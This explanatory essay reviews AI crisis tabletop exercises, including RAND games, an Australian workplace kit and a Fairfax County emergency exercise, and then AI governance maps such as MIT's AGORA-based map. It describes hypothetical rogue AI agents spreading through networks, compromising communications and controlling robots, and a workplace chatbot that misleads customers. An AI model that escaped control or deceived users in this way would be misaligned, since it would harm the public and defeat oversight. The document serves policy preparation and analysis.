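| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
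| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Necessary partner |

The government can't do all of these at once. If the attacker was a rogue AI, mobilising against China would alienate the country whose help the government most needs. If the attacker was China, opening government networks to joint work with China would help the enemy. Players in all four groups therefore suggested that the government invest in tracing AI attacks quickly.

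They also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps may be the most useful product of the first turn, because the government could start them without settling any argument about AGI.

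Players also said they would favour more aggressive action if they were unsure whether further attacks were coming. Combined with the first problem, this is worrying, because a group that doesn't know who attacked or whether more attacks are coming may act most forcefully when it is least likely to choose the right target.

Every group considered shutting down the systems under attack, then doubted that the government could do it. Players didn't know which kinds of robots and vehicles were most vulnerable, and private companies make and own them. To decide which infrastructure to protect first, players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors, but they wanted much more detail about what was most at risk. They also asked how an emergency shutdown would affect the economy, but nobody had an estimate.

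In the second turn, players learn that rogue AI agents carried out the attack, which settles the question that had divided them. But the agents don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want. In every run, players tried to attack the agents without knowing how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group also wanted to work with China and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for this kind of emergency.

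Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying robots that could be dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would wreck machines the country needed for its recovery. Both groups agreed that the government would need a message, but neither settled on one. This gap matters for explaining AI risk to the public because a group of national security specialists could not decide what an ordinary person should do.

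The best example of an exercise exposing a flaw in a plan came from a single run. Players in all four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. Someone in one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks, so the coordinators might have no trustworthy way to talk to each other. People who see exercises as crisis preparation expect them to reveal flaws like this one, which is obvious once someone has mentioned it and undermines most of the other recommendations.

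It also shows why one session is not enough. If each group has a one in four chance of spotting such a flaw, a single session would miss it 75 per cent of the time, four sessions would all miss it about 32 per cent of the time, and ten sessions about 6 per cent. This is a good argument for short exercises that organisers can repeat cheaply. The estimate is very rough, because it rests on one success in four runs, and groups of people with similar careers may share the same blind spots, which would make repetition less effective.

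Still, the players mostly identified the lack of a plan rather than flaws in one, and it is hardly surprising that the United States had no detailed playbook for a worldwide outbreak of rogue AI agents. Future sessions could be more informative, because RAND proposes to give groups draft playbooks to criticise and to let some players trace the attack quickly. If players who knew the culprit from the start still could not agree on a response, for instance, investing in faster tracing would look less worthwhile.

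### Hundreds of games

Girven reports that RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That averages 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. RAND's later *"Day After" AGI Games* reports "hundreds" of simulations.

The scenarios cover very different crises. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within a year, while an American company says it has already succeeded and asks Washington for help. Players repeatedly wanted a credible way to check such a claim. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create.

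*Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* by Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) also raises verification. It draws on 26 games about an economic crisis and about the role of business and civil society, and recommends that the government learn to evaluate advanced AI itself instead of relying on company reports. The same need has therefore appeared in scenarios about a Chinese moonshot and about mass unemployment, which is better evidence for it than many runs of one scenario would be.

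The economic games also exposed a problem with taxes. If AI lets companies produce more with fewer workers, the government collects less income tax just when more people need its help. Players in nearly every game warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They also worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist governments. Shenk and colleagues suggest monitoring the job market in real time and passing emergency spending measures in advance that take effect once job losses cross a set threshold. They also want governments to try out shorter working weeks and a universal basic income before a crisis leaves no time to debate them.

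Players could not resolve one conflict. Adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, but slowing down could mean losing ground to China.

*Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* by Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) examines that unrest. In seven games, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to work out who was responsible, this time because protest, foreign propaganda and sabotage were mixed together. State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication from Washington. Players thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak or too slow.

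Arnold and colleagues also report that the propaganda succeeded because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. This may well be true, but a game can't establish it. No real audience saw the propaganda, and its success was part of the story RAND had written. The finding is a view the players came to hold about public opinion, and a survey or an experiment would test it better. The advice that follows from it, to treat public trust as a matter of national security, is sensible on other grounds.

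RAND has also published a report on loss of control and related breakdowns, based on 26 games across five scenarios. These include Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and energy crises in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. The report treats loss of technical control as something that could happen alongside economic collapse and a loss of public trust in institutions. It sets out players' views on what governments and companies should prepare beforehand, what they would have to decide once a crisis began, and which playbooks they would need. It shares the Business and Civil Society scenario with the economic report, so some games may appear in both counts. RAND has published a separate report on 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios.

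Most of these games focus on governments, but governments may not be able to act in time. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, point out that private companies do most of the advanced research and that technology moves faster than regulation. They combined five tabletop exercises with interviews and existing research to examine what businesses and civil society could do where governments fall short. This mix suits the question better than games alone because interviews can show what organisations already do.

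All of these findings rest on what players said. In the Robot Insurgency, notetakers recorded both the needs players stated and those their discussion seemed to imply, so some findings are partly the analysts' interpretation. For the economic report, an internal AI tool combined the notes and researchers checked the result. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency between runs, which is reasonable for improving the discussion but makes the groups harder to compare.

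Statements of this kind are good evidence of what experienced people think they would need, but poor evidence that those things would work. RAND did not measure whether a back channel to Beijing would have contained the agents, whether players were better prepared afterwards, or whether their beliefs changed. If the purpose of the exercises is to make a government readier, the first two omissions matter a great deal and the third hardly matters.

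### A kit for ordinary workplaces

The same approach works on a much smaller scale in ordinary workplaces. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) is an Australian government kit that lets a workplace run an exercise in an hour. It needs three to five people, including a facilitator, who can be anyone in the organisation. According to the kit, participants don't need technical knowledge, and a mix of roles works best.

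The kit has three scenarios. In one, a chatbot gives customers misleading information. In another, a tool that screens job applicants raises concerns about discrimination. In the third, a grant application written with AI turns out to contain inaccurate citations and claims. A small firm could face problems like these now, and none of them involves a rogue agent or a war.

Participants read the centre's guidance on good AI practice beforehand but see the scenario only on the day. The facilitator introduces it in ten minutes, and the group then has ten minutes for a first discussion. Over the next half-hour the facilitator adds injects that increase the pressure, and the group spends the last ten minutes agreeing what to do. The centre tells facilitators to open by saying that the purpose is to find weaknesses in systems and that nobody will be blamed. This reassurance matters more in an office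 than in a RAND game, because the person who bought the chatbot may be taking part.

In the chatbot scenario, called "Sam, the helpful assistant", an AI assistant makes a business more efficient but starts to mislead its customers. The facilitator steers the group towards four questions:

- Who is accountable for what the AI does?
- How would the organisation find out that customers had come to harm, and what would it do for them?
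- How do people keep oversight of the chatbot?
- What controls apply to tools that the organisation buys from someone else?

Much of the exercise's value comes from the follow-up questions. When someone says "We would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has promised customers a five-year guarantee on a boiler that is guaranteed for only two. The manager says the shop would honour the promise. The facilitator asks who can approve the cost, but only the owner can, and she is on holiday. Someone else says the shop would switch the chatbot off, but only the supplier has the password. In about five minutes, the team has found two gaps that it can fix by Friday, without learning anything about how language models work.

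Discussions like this can easily drift into complaints about the supplier or ideas for repairing the software. The centre tells facilitators to bring the group back to who decides and who is responsible. At the end, the team chooses up to three main problems and one to three actions it could realistically make progress on within a few months, and makes someone responsible for each. The facilitator then sends round a short summary.

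The kit comes much closer than RAND's exercises to showing an ordinary person what she could do herself, but it does so by leaving out the larger dangers. An employee who plays all three scenarios will learn more about who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes, but nothing about why some researchers fear losing control of advanced AI. The kit also depends heavily on the facilitator. If the facilitator accepts "we would check the policy" as an answer, the team will probably finish the hour wrongly believing it is prepared.

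### Emergency services in Fairfax County

An exercise in Virginia was between these two in scale. On 30 January 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that campaigned for AI safety rules, brought together public safety leaders, federal officials and AI experts at Fairfax County's emergency operations centre. *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes presentations on how AI was improving, followed by discussions of several scenarios. The scenarios involved AI tools that already existed or that experts expected within 6 to 12 months.

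The group's Mark Reddish, who is also a certified firefighter, wrote about the day for a fire service magazine. Reddish (2025) reports in *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* that participants saw three immediate dangers to emergency call centres: stronger cyberattacks, misinformation that makes people distrust first responders, and fake emergency calls that are almost impossible to tell from real ones. He expected AI systems to be able to coordinate such calls on a large scale soon.

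One of Reddish's examples shows how a small gap could matter. A caller using a clone of a station officer's voice tells a fire crew to take its engine across town for training, and a fire breaks out near the station while the engine is away. Reddish proposes that crews call back to confirm any unusual order. A department could adopt this rule in a day, at almost no cost, and it would also stop a human impostor.

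Reddish also recommends that departments write procedures for suspected waves of fake calls, build information channels that their staff trust, train with their antidote kits for chemical attacks, and keep up with what new AI tools can do. Some of these steps are much vaguer than the callback rule, and he does not say which of them he would have recommended without the discussion.

The exercise also seems to have made participants more concerned about AI. Of the emergency responders surveyed beforehand, 87 per cent were not at all or only slightly concerned that AI would disrupt their work. By the end, Reddish writes, the overwhelming majority of participants were significantly more concerned and believed that AI could disrupt emergency response within six months. He gives no comparable percentage for the end of the day and does not say whether the people surveyed beforehand were the ones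 who attended. Participants also heard presentations that day from an organisation that wanted them to worry, so the scenarios may not have caused the change.

The officials at Fairfax found ways to reduce some of the risks, but some problems had no easy fix. Reddish asks what a fire department should do about a tenth report of a burning building after nine fake ones. If it sends a full crew every time, whoever is making the calls can keep its engines away from real fires. If it sends fewer people to the tenth, and that fire is real, someone may die because of a decision the department made in advance. A department that has argued about this beforehand may still choose badly, but its dispatcher won't have to invent a policy during the call.

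## The case for mapping who governs AI

A resident whose emergency call goes unanswered wants to know who was responsible, what rules they were supposed to follow and where she can complain. People who build governance maps think the public needs answers like these before it can judge an AI risk or do anything about it.

The claim that governance maps help people judge a risk is somewhat persuasive. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which compares AI rules in five jurisdictions, argues that loose use of the phrase "AI regulation" gives the public a false sense of safety. The British government uses the phrase for an approach with no legally binding requirements, while companies that break the European Union's AI Act face financial penalties. People who don't know the difference may trust an AI product more than they should.

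The claim about acting is stronger. People can worry about a flood without knowing who maintains the riverbank, but they can't demand repairs until they find out. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) add in *AI-Voyager* that governments often define automated decisions and harms before the people affected can question the wording. They think the public could spot where a law is vague if they had access to its exact text. Keeping track of so much legislation is difficult, though. American lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in three years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *CNTR AISLE Portal Makes Sense of AI Policy Bills in the US*, which describes a website Brown University built to help the public follow them.

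### Documents, countries and actors

The MIT AI Governance Map is a map of documents, with a grid of risks and laws. A map of countries gives each country a score or a profile, so that a reader can compare Chile with Kenya, for example. A map of actors shows the people and organisations involved in governing AI.

Mapping AI's *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* is an actor map that is still being tested. It covers anyone who might shape American AI policy, from AI companies and chipmakers to congressional offices, unions and journalists, and shows where they stand on questions such as how risky the technology is. Mapping AI calculates each position as a weighted average, giving people's descriptions of themselves more weight than other people's observations of them. This makes it harder for opponents to misrepresent someone. But a company that praised regulation in public and lobbied against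 it in private would probably look friendlier to regulation than it is.

Influence is also different from responsibility, since a lobbyist can shape a law without having any duties under it. Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduces a map of influence, covering wealthy companies, lobbyists and the hundreds of millions of dollars involved. The Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies* is more useful for finding out who has formal powers, because it describes the regulatory authority, budgets and AI programmes of each part of the executive branch.

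### How the MIT map is made

The map draws on AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024), screeners look for texts that "directly and substantively" address AI. They exclude a bill that mentions AI only in its opening remarks, but may include a law on driverless cars even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

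Screeners generally leave out laws older than modern machine learning, even if they apply to AI. The archive therefore excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include official guidance on applying it to racially discriminatory AI. Screeners also divide very large laws, such as the annual act that authorises American defence spending, and enter each part about AI as a separate document.

AGORA's staff then label the documents by hand, using 77 codes for things like bias, harm to health and audits. One person reads the whole text and a second reviews the labels. As a test, Arnold and colleagues had two pairs of staff code the same 21 documents. The pairs' agreement score was 0.83 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 on the code they found hardest. Even trained people with a codebook disagree about what some laws cover, so a language model can't be expected to give a single right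 answer every time.

The MIT researchers wanted their own labels, but too many documents had accumulated for people to read them all. In October 2025, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) announced a pilot covering more than 950 documents. CSET, which worked with the researchers, reports that they first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify the rest.

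The pilot rated coverage on a five-point scale. For the April 2026 update, the researchers switched to three levels of coverage (none, minimal and good). They also rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident, according to a summary of the update, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, on the Substack Learn By Doing With Steven.

The shorter scale is more reliable because it leaves less room for disagreement. Suppose a bill about school software has one paragraph requiring suppliers to protect pupils' data. On a five-point scale, three careful readers might give it a 2, a 3 and a 4 for privacy. On the shorter scale, they only have to decide whether the coverage is minimal or good. The drawback is that "good" includes both a decent paragraph and an entire privacy law.

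### What the April 2026 version found

The update uses the contents of AGORA as of 23 March 2026. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) lists the six taxonomies the researchers used, each of which classifies a different aspect of a document.

| Taxonomy | Question | Main findings, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Which of 24 kinds of risk does it address? | Most covered: security, unreliable systems, privacy, transparency. Least covered: the welfare and rights of AIs, interacting AI systems, the devaluing of human work and culture, concentration of power, environmental harm |
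| Actor | Who proposed it, who must comply, and who enforces it? | Oversight usually falls to governance bodies, and duties to the companies that develop or use AI |
| Sector | Which industries does it cover? | Most: public administration, scientific research, information, national security. Least: hotels and food, administrative services, property |
| Lifecycle stage | Which of six stages does it cover, from planning an AI system to monitoring it? | Release and monitoring get more attention than the collection of data |
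| Legislative status | Is it hard law, soft law or something else, and is it in force? | Mostly hard law, but less than half of that is in force |
| Technical scope | Which of ten technical terms does it use? | Broad terms such as "AI system" dominate, and few documents single out the most advanced models |

The table leaves out one of the most covered risks listed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, "governance failure". On an earlier version of its dashboard, the initiative warned that the model did not identify this category reliably enough for the finding to be used. The problem seems to remain after the update, since the April summary reports that the model still too readily labels texts with phrases like "risk management" as covering governance failure.

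The pilot had produced similar results. Its most covered risks were governance failure, security and lack of transparency, and its three least covered were AI welfare, interacting AI systems and the devaluing of human effort. This similarity is only mildly reassuring about the method, because both versions use a language model to read largely the same archive. Differences between the versions are even harder to interpret because the documents, the scale and the instructions all changed, so a risk that rose in the ranking did not necessarily attract more legislation.

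Lay readers may be most surprised that more than half of the "hard law" on the map currently binds nobody. The MIT AI Risk Initiative defines hard law as obligations that a court or an authority can enforce, but its category includes bills that never passed. According to the April summary, 44 per cent of the hard-law documents are in force, 43 per cent are defunct and 12 per cent are still proposals. (The dashboard gives slightly different figures, with 43 per cent in force and 46 per cent defunct.) Readers who want to know what protects them now can filter the chart to show only enacted documents.

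### Scoring 196 countries

The AI Regulation Map covers far more ground with far fewer people. Ria, a software engineer in Chile with no background in policy, began it as a course project and returned to it in 2026. In *AI Regulation Map* (2026), Ria explains that every country gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions:

- regulation status, from no engagement with AI to binding rules across the whole economy
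- policy levers, the range of tools a government uses
- enforcement, from rules on paper to routine audits and published penalties
- governance type, from one central regulator to powers spread among agencies, courts and states
- actor involvement, from closed government circles to broad public participation.

Each score is the average of four sub-indicators, which have written definitions and also run from 1 to 5. The "maturity index" is the average of the first three dimensions. Ria leaves out the other two because they describe how a country governs AI, not how well.

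Claude does the research. On the first of each month, an automated program has the model recheck any country whose record is old or thin. If the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has records on a country's AI policies, the model uses those instead of web searches and its own memory. Each country has a confidence label, and a low one means there was little public information about it. Readers can hide the low-confidence countries, or click on a country to see the reasoning and sources behind its scores.

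An invented example shows what the index can hide. Country A has a sweeping AI law and many policy tools but almost never enforces anything, so it scores 5, 4 and 1. Country B has narrower rules and enforces them fairly well, so it scores 3, 3 and 4. Both have an index of 3.3. Someone harmed by an AI system is probably much better off in Country B, but the two countries would look identical on a map coloured by the index. Ria has added a chart that plots enforcement against regulation, where the two countries would be far apart.

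The scores are also relative. A 5 means the global frontier, set by the two or three most advanced jurisdictions, so a country's score can drop from one month to the next without the country changing any law. Relative scores are useful for comparing governments, but they mislead a reader who wants to know whether she is less protected than she was last year, unless she reads the explanation.

Ria says that nobody has audited the scores and that the model can misread or miss things, especially in other languages. Ria's defence is that one person could not otherwise update a map of 196 countries every month. That seems right, but it only justifies the map's breadth, not the accuracy of any particular score. The confidence labels help less than they appear to because they describe how much information was available. If a government publishes a great deal and Claude misunderstands it, the label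 could still be high. A more cautious alternative is to cover fewer countries. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, covers only 29 jurisdictions.

### An emergency line fails

Suppose a county buys an AI system to answer emergency calls when its operators are busy. One night the system misclassifies 60 genuine calls as pranks and puts them on hold. This failure is more mundane than the attacks officials discussed in Fairfax County, but an ordinary person might encounter it sooner. A resident whose father waited 40 minutes for an ambulance tries each kind of map.

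On the MIT map, she first has to work out which risk she is dealing with. The right category is "lack of capability or robustness", a label that few people outside the field would think of. It is among the best-covered risks. She filters the chart for enacted documents, then opens individual texts through the MIT AI Risk Initiative's search page. If her state has passed a law about AI in public services, and the archive includes it, she may learn what the county should have done before it switched the system on.

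She probably won't find the laws that matter most to her. If she wants compensation, she may need ordinary negligence law, which is centuries older than AI. Arnold and colleagues say that AGORA leaves out such general law and can't replace careful analysis of a particular place and use. It would also leave out the county's contract with its supplier, and her state's rules for emergency call centres unless they had been amended to deal with AI.

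The country map gives her a score for the United States, a summary of the main laws and some sources. The governance-type score could be useful for directing her beyond Washington to her state and the courts. Otherwise she learns the same things as a resident of any other American county, including one that doesn't use AI on its emergency line.

On the actor map, she can look for legislators who care about AI and groups that campaign on it. The map would help if she wanted to change the law, and it is the only one of the three that might lead her to allies. But it covers people who shape national policy, and the official who signed the county's contract is unlikely to be one of them. Similarly, the guide to federal agencies leaves out state and local government.

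After an evening's work, she would know a fair amount about American AI policy but still not know whom to call. The information she needs would fit on one page: who runs the line, who supplied the system, who can switch it off, who investigates failures and where to send a complaint. The Australian workplace kit includes similar questions for small firms about their chatbots. A county could publish this local map before anything went wrong, and it would help her more than any of the large ones.

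The large maps would be more useful to other people after the same failure. A journalist could check whether other states had rules that might have prevented it. A state legislator could look for wording to copy, which is one of the uses Arnold and colleagues intended for the archive. They designed AGORA mainly for scholars, AI developers and people who work in governance, so an ordinary resident understandably gets less out of it.

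### Mentioning a risk and enforcing a rule

Even a document that is in force may merely mention a risk, so a map of documents can recreate the false sense of safety it is supposed to correct.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026) tests how much of this coverage has any force. It scores 21 prominent documents, including the EU AI Act, international declarations and AI companies' own safety policies, on 29 risks. A document gets 0 if it does not address the risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it contains specific provisions and 3 if it backs them with audits, penalties or similar measures. Grouping the risks into eight broad areas gives a grid of 168 cells, one for each document in each area. Of these, 58 per cent score 0, 30 per cent score 1 and 10 per cent score 2. Only 2 per cent, or about three cells, score 3, nearly all of them in two European laws.

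A map that coloured every cell scoring 1 or more would look 42 per cent full, while one that coloured only the cells with enforcement would be almost blank. Both would be accurate, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions from them. Even a score of 3 means only that a document provides for enforcement, not that anybody has carried it out. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* makes a similar criticism of Stanford University's AI Index, which it describes as the best tracker of legislation but says measures the volume of governance, not its quality. At the April 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, participants wanted mapping projects to record which measures reduce risk. This information would be far more useful to the public, but far harder to collect than the texts of laws.

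Scores in the same grid can hide a lot of judgement. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy averages 2.3 on risks to do with keeping AI under control, while the EU AI Act averages 1.3. A lay reader might conclude that the company's promises protect her better than the law does, though she can't take Anthropic to court for breaking its own policy. The 2.3 also contradicts the post's claim that no voluntary or corporate document scores 3 on any individual risk, because without a 3 the average can't be above 2. The post rightly includes the reasoning behind each score so that people can challenge it, but someone who only glances at the colours would never notice the problem.

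### Gaps that may not be gaps

Empty cells in a governance map can mislead readers as much as full ones. The MIT map and the 21-document grid both find little coverage of economic risks, and their agreement is some evidence of a real gap because they use different sets of documents and different methods. But both focus on documents written about AI or digital technology. Governments have long used competition law against companies that become too powerful, and employment law when firms dismiss workers. These laws also apply to AI companies, but the AGORA archive's rules generally exclude them, so part of the apparent gap on concentrated power may reflect what the archive collects.

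The MIT findings on sectors have a similar weakness. According to the April summary, the model can classify a document's sector accurately only if the text names the industry. A law on automated hiring that applies to every employer covers hotels but might never mention them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that lawmakers have paid less attention to industries close to everyday life, such as hotels, food and property. They may have, but general laws that don't list industries would produce the same pattern.

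Arnold and colleagues have a good reason for leaving out the older laws. Almost any law might apply to AI somehow, so including them would leave the archive without clear limits. The rule makes sense for researchers studying how governments have responded to AI, but it suits the public less well, because a resident doesn't care whether legislators had AI in mind when they passed the law that protects her.

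Some real gaps may also not matter much. AI welfare is among the least covered risks on the MIT map, and whether that is a failure or common sense depends on one's view of machine minds. Readers need more than coverage to decide which gaps deserve attention. *Peaks and Valleys*, by the American nonprofit Fathom, compares gaps in US policy with public concern and with experts' ratings of each risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative separately surveys experts about which risks are most severe and who is responsible for them. Combining that survey with the map would bring it closer to answering the resident's question, though experts' views on who should be responsible can differ from the law.

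### An American archive read by a machine

AGORA has been weighted toward American documents since its launch. In July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully labelled documents were US federal laws and regulations, or parts of them.

AGORA's practice of splitting up large laws skews the count further. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) examined 147 AI-related laws that Congress had enacted since 2020, and most came from annual defence acts. Because screeners enter each relevant part separately, one defence act can count as dozens of documents, while a country that put all its AI rules into a single law might get one entry. The number of documents is therefore a poor measure of how much law there is, and national security looks heavily governed partly because of how Congress groups its AI rules into laws.

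Nobody yet knows how often the language model is wrong. The original comparison covered six documents, fewer than 1 per cent of the pilot archive. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says it has tested the model's reliability and spot-checks the results, but a systematic validation study is still under way. A reliable model gives similar answers when the same question is repeated, but those answers can still be wrong, as they seem to be about governance failure. The model also has difficulty distinguishing the release of an AI system from the monitoring that follows, which weakens any comparison between those two stages.

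The makers ask readers to treat the scores as signs of broad patterns, not precise measurements. They plan to add more countries and have people check more of the model's work. They also tell AI assistants not to present the data as legal advice, and to give the snapshot's date where possible. The date matters because rules can change. One of the five sets of rules in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* was President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, before the comparison came out.

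These are fair replies to a researcher, who will read the notes and can download the data. But they depend on a doubtful reader opening the document to check, and a member of the public sees the chart first, with the caveats underneath.

### Whether ordinary people can read the maps

No published study appears to have tested whether lay people understand a map of who governs AI. There is evidence that people want such maps. In *Solo to Global*, Ray, a technology lawyer, describes single-handedly building another world map of AI laws and reports more than 41,000 active users. But that figure doesn't show who they were or what they understood.

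The MIT team acknowledges the problem in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026), which describes the initiative's datasets as "inaccessible to a casual audience". Their Navigator website puts research on a risk, real incidents and governance documents on the same page. A resident could start from reports of other AI failures, which is easier than starting from a category of law. Still, Michaels and colleagues list policymakers, researchers, auditors and companies as the intended users, and they leave readers to work out the connections between the datasets. They were also evidently unsure whether the pages were legible, since they asked users about this.

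Research on a map of AI risks offers some help, though that map does not cover governance. For *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2025) first asked 40 Americans with an interest in technology to write to regulators requesting either a ban on facial recognition or its wider use. Together, they thought of only 22 uses for the technology. The researchers then showed them three ways of presenting its risks: a dashboard to explore, an infographic that told a story, and a simulation with menus. More than half chose the infographic because it broke the subject into manageable pieces, though some worried that it could be slanted. The MIT map, with its seven dashboards and dropdown filters, is much closer to the dashboard than to the infographic.

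The researchers then built an atlas in which each dot represents one of 138 uses of facial recognition and is accompanied by its risks, benefits and ways to reduce the harm. They tested it on 140 people who matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and compared it with a map of incidents from an existing database. People found the atlas easier to use and more helpful in making up their minds about facial recognition. This suggests that a map designed for the public can do better than one adapted from an expert database. But ratings of usability and helpfulness are closer to measures of enjoyment than of knowledge, and the atlas doesn't show who is in charge.

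Gaikwad and colleagues come closer to addressing the question. Their system lets people search 3,653 governance documents, from city policies to national strategies, and ask an AI assistant about them. Each answer has citations that open the relevant passage. The resident with the failed emergency line could upload her county's policy, which none of the large maps would include. Finding the right text is still a weak point. When the system had to find the relevant documents first, it retrieved 83 per cent of the evidence on average, against 99 per cent on a different test where the documents were already chosen.

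They also watched 24 people, six of them in pilot sessions, explore two AI bills that were new to them. The citations made the answers look well founded, and participants mostly trusted the answers, rarely opening the sources even though they were one click away. The study was small and tested a chatbot rather than a map, but its findings still count against the makers' main defence.

The same study supports the makers on a more basic point, which is that people with no background in AI law wanted to know who was responsible. When the researchers asked participants what they would change in the bills, most suggestions were about how the rules would work in practice: what a bill covered, how licensing and data storage would operate, and who would enforce it. Enforcement is also what the existing maps record least well.

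## The case that exercises mislead

Designers of AI exercises say that people accept a strange future more readily after acting in it. Sceptics agree but think this is the problem, because it also happens when the future is badly designed. A player doesn't choose the designer's assumptions, may never hear them stated, and afterwards remembers the events of the exercise rather than the assumptions behind them.

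Some of the sharpest critics of wargames run them professionally. Rubel (2006), then head of wargaming at the US Naval War College, complains in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that amateurs and con artists can produce large, expensive games that look successful but are worthless or misleading. He argues that the field has no accepted way to tell such games from good ones, and that people who have invested heavily in a game have little reason to look for faults. PolicyEd, an educational site from Stanford's Hoover Institution, notes that senior officials often rely on lessons from games they once played. Organisations have therefore changed a game's rules to influence the outcome, or leaked results that helped their cause.

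Neither source is about AI, but AI exercises are more prone to the problem than most, because nobody has seen a real race to superintelligence to compare them with. A naval officer can compare a game about convoys with real convoys.

### Why imagined events seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, though they had learned nothing new about either man. Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is partly by how easily one can imagine it.

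In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, but imagining it had the same effect with or without an explanation. A player might likewise leave an exercise more worried about AI without having heard a good reason to be.

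Detail can have a similar effect. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment in which 245 students estimated the chances of various events in the coming year. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together. The second can't be more likely than the first, because the first covers floods from any cause, including earthquakes.

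Experts made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 people, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, so the longer story seemed more likely even though it required both events to happen.

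No one in these experiments compared the two versions. The added detail raised the forecasters' estimates, but all the estimates stayed low, so it didn't convince them. But the forecasters had read only a single sentence, while an exercise supplies hours of detail.

Scenario writers make a story convincing by giving each event a plausible cause, but every added event makes the whole story less likely. The table shows this with invented numbers. Each step is 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened.

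| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds an AI that programs better than any human | 80% | 80% |
| A rival government steals a copy | 80% | 64% |
| Both sides let AI do most of their research | 80% | 51% |
| The AI acquires goals that nobody intended | 80% | 41% |
| Nobody notices until it is in wide use | 80% | 33% |

Each step looks likely, but the chance that they all happen is only about 33 per cent. The AI Futures Project's exercise opens after events much like the first two steps. Its players would play through only the later steps, which have a 51 per cent chance of all happening once the first two have. A player who forgets that the opening was a guess may therefore put the chance of the whole story at 51 per cent instead of 33.

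Sceptics can overuse this arithmetic, though, because the 33 per cent is the chance of only one route to disaster, and there may be others. With ten unrelated routes, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 40 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make people underrate outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A single exercise could therefore leave players too sure of one disaster while they underrate the overall risk.

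### Where the designer's choices enter

A designer's influence starts with what players must take as given. Rubel describes a large Naval War College game in 2000 in which players had to decide very fast at the start of a war. The organisers had a small group of experts play the national leadership and pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. This let the military players strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The verdict afterwards was that fast, computer-networked command was a very good thing. Rubel thinks the game couldn't support that verdict because its national leadership was so unrealistic. The organisers had built the conclusion into the set-up, probably without meaning to.

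Designers' simplifications can also understate the danger. *AgentBnB* (2025), which proposes a new kind of cybersecurity exercise, criticises traditional ones for relying on fixed scripts and overlooking how legal, executive and technical teams depend on one another. An AI exercise with the same faults could make a crisis look easier to manage than it would be.

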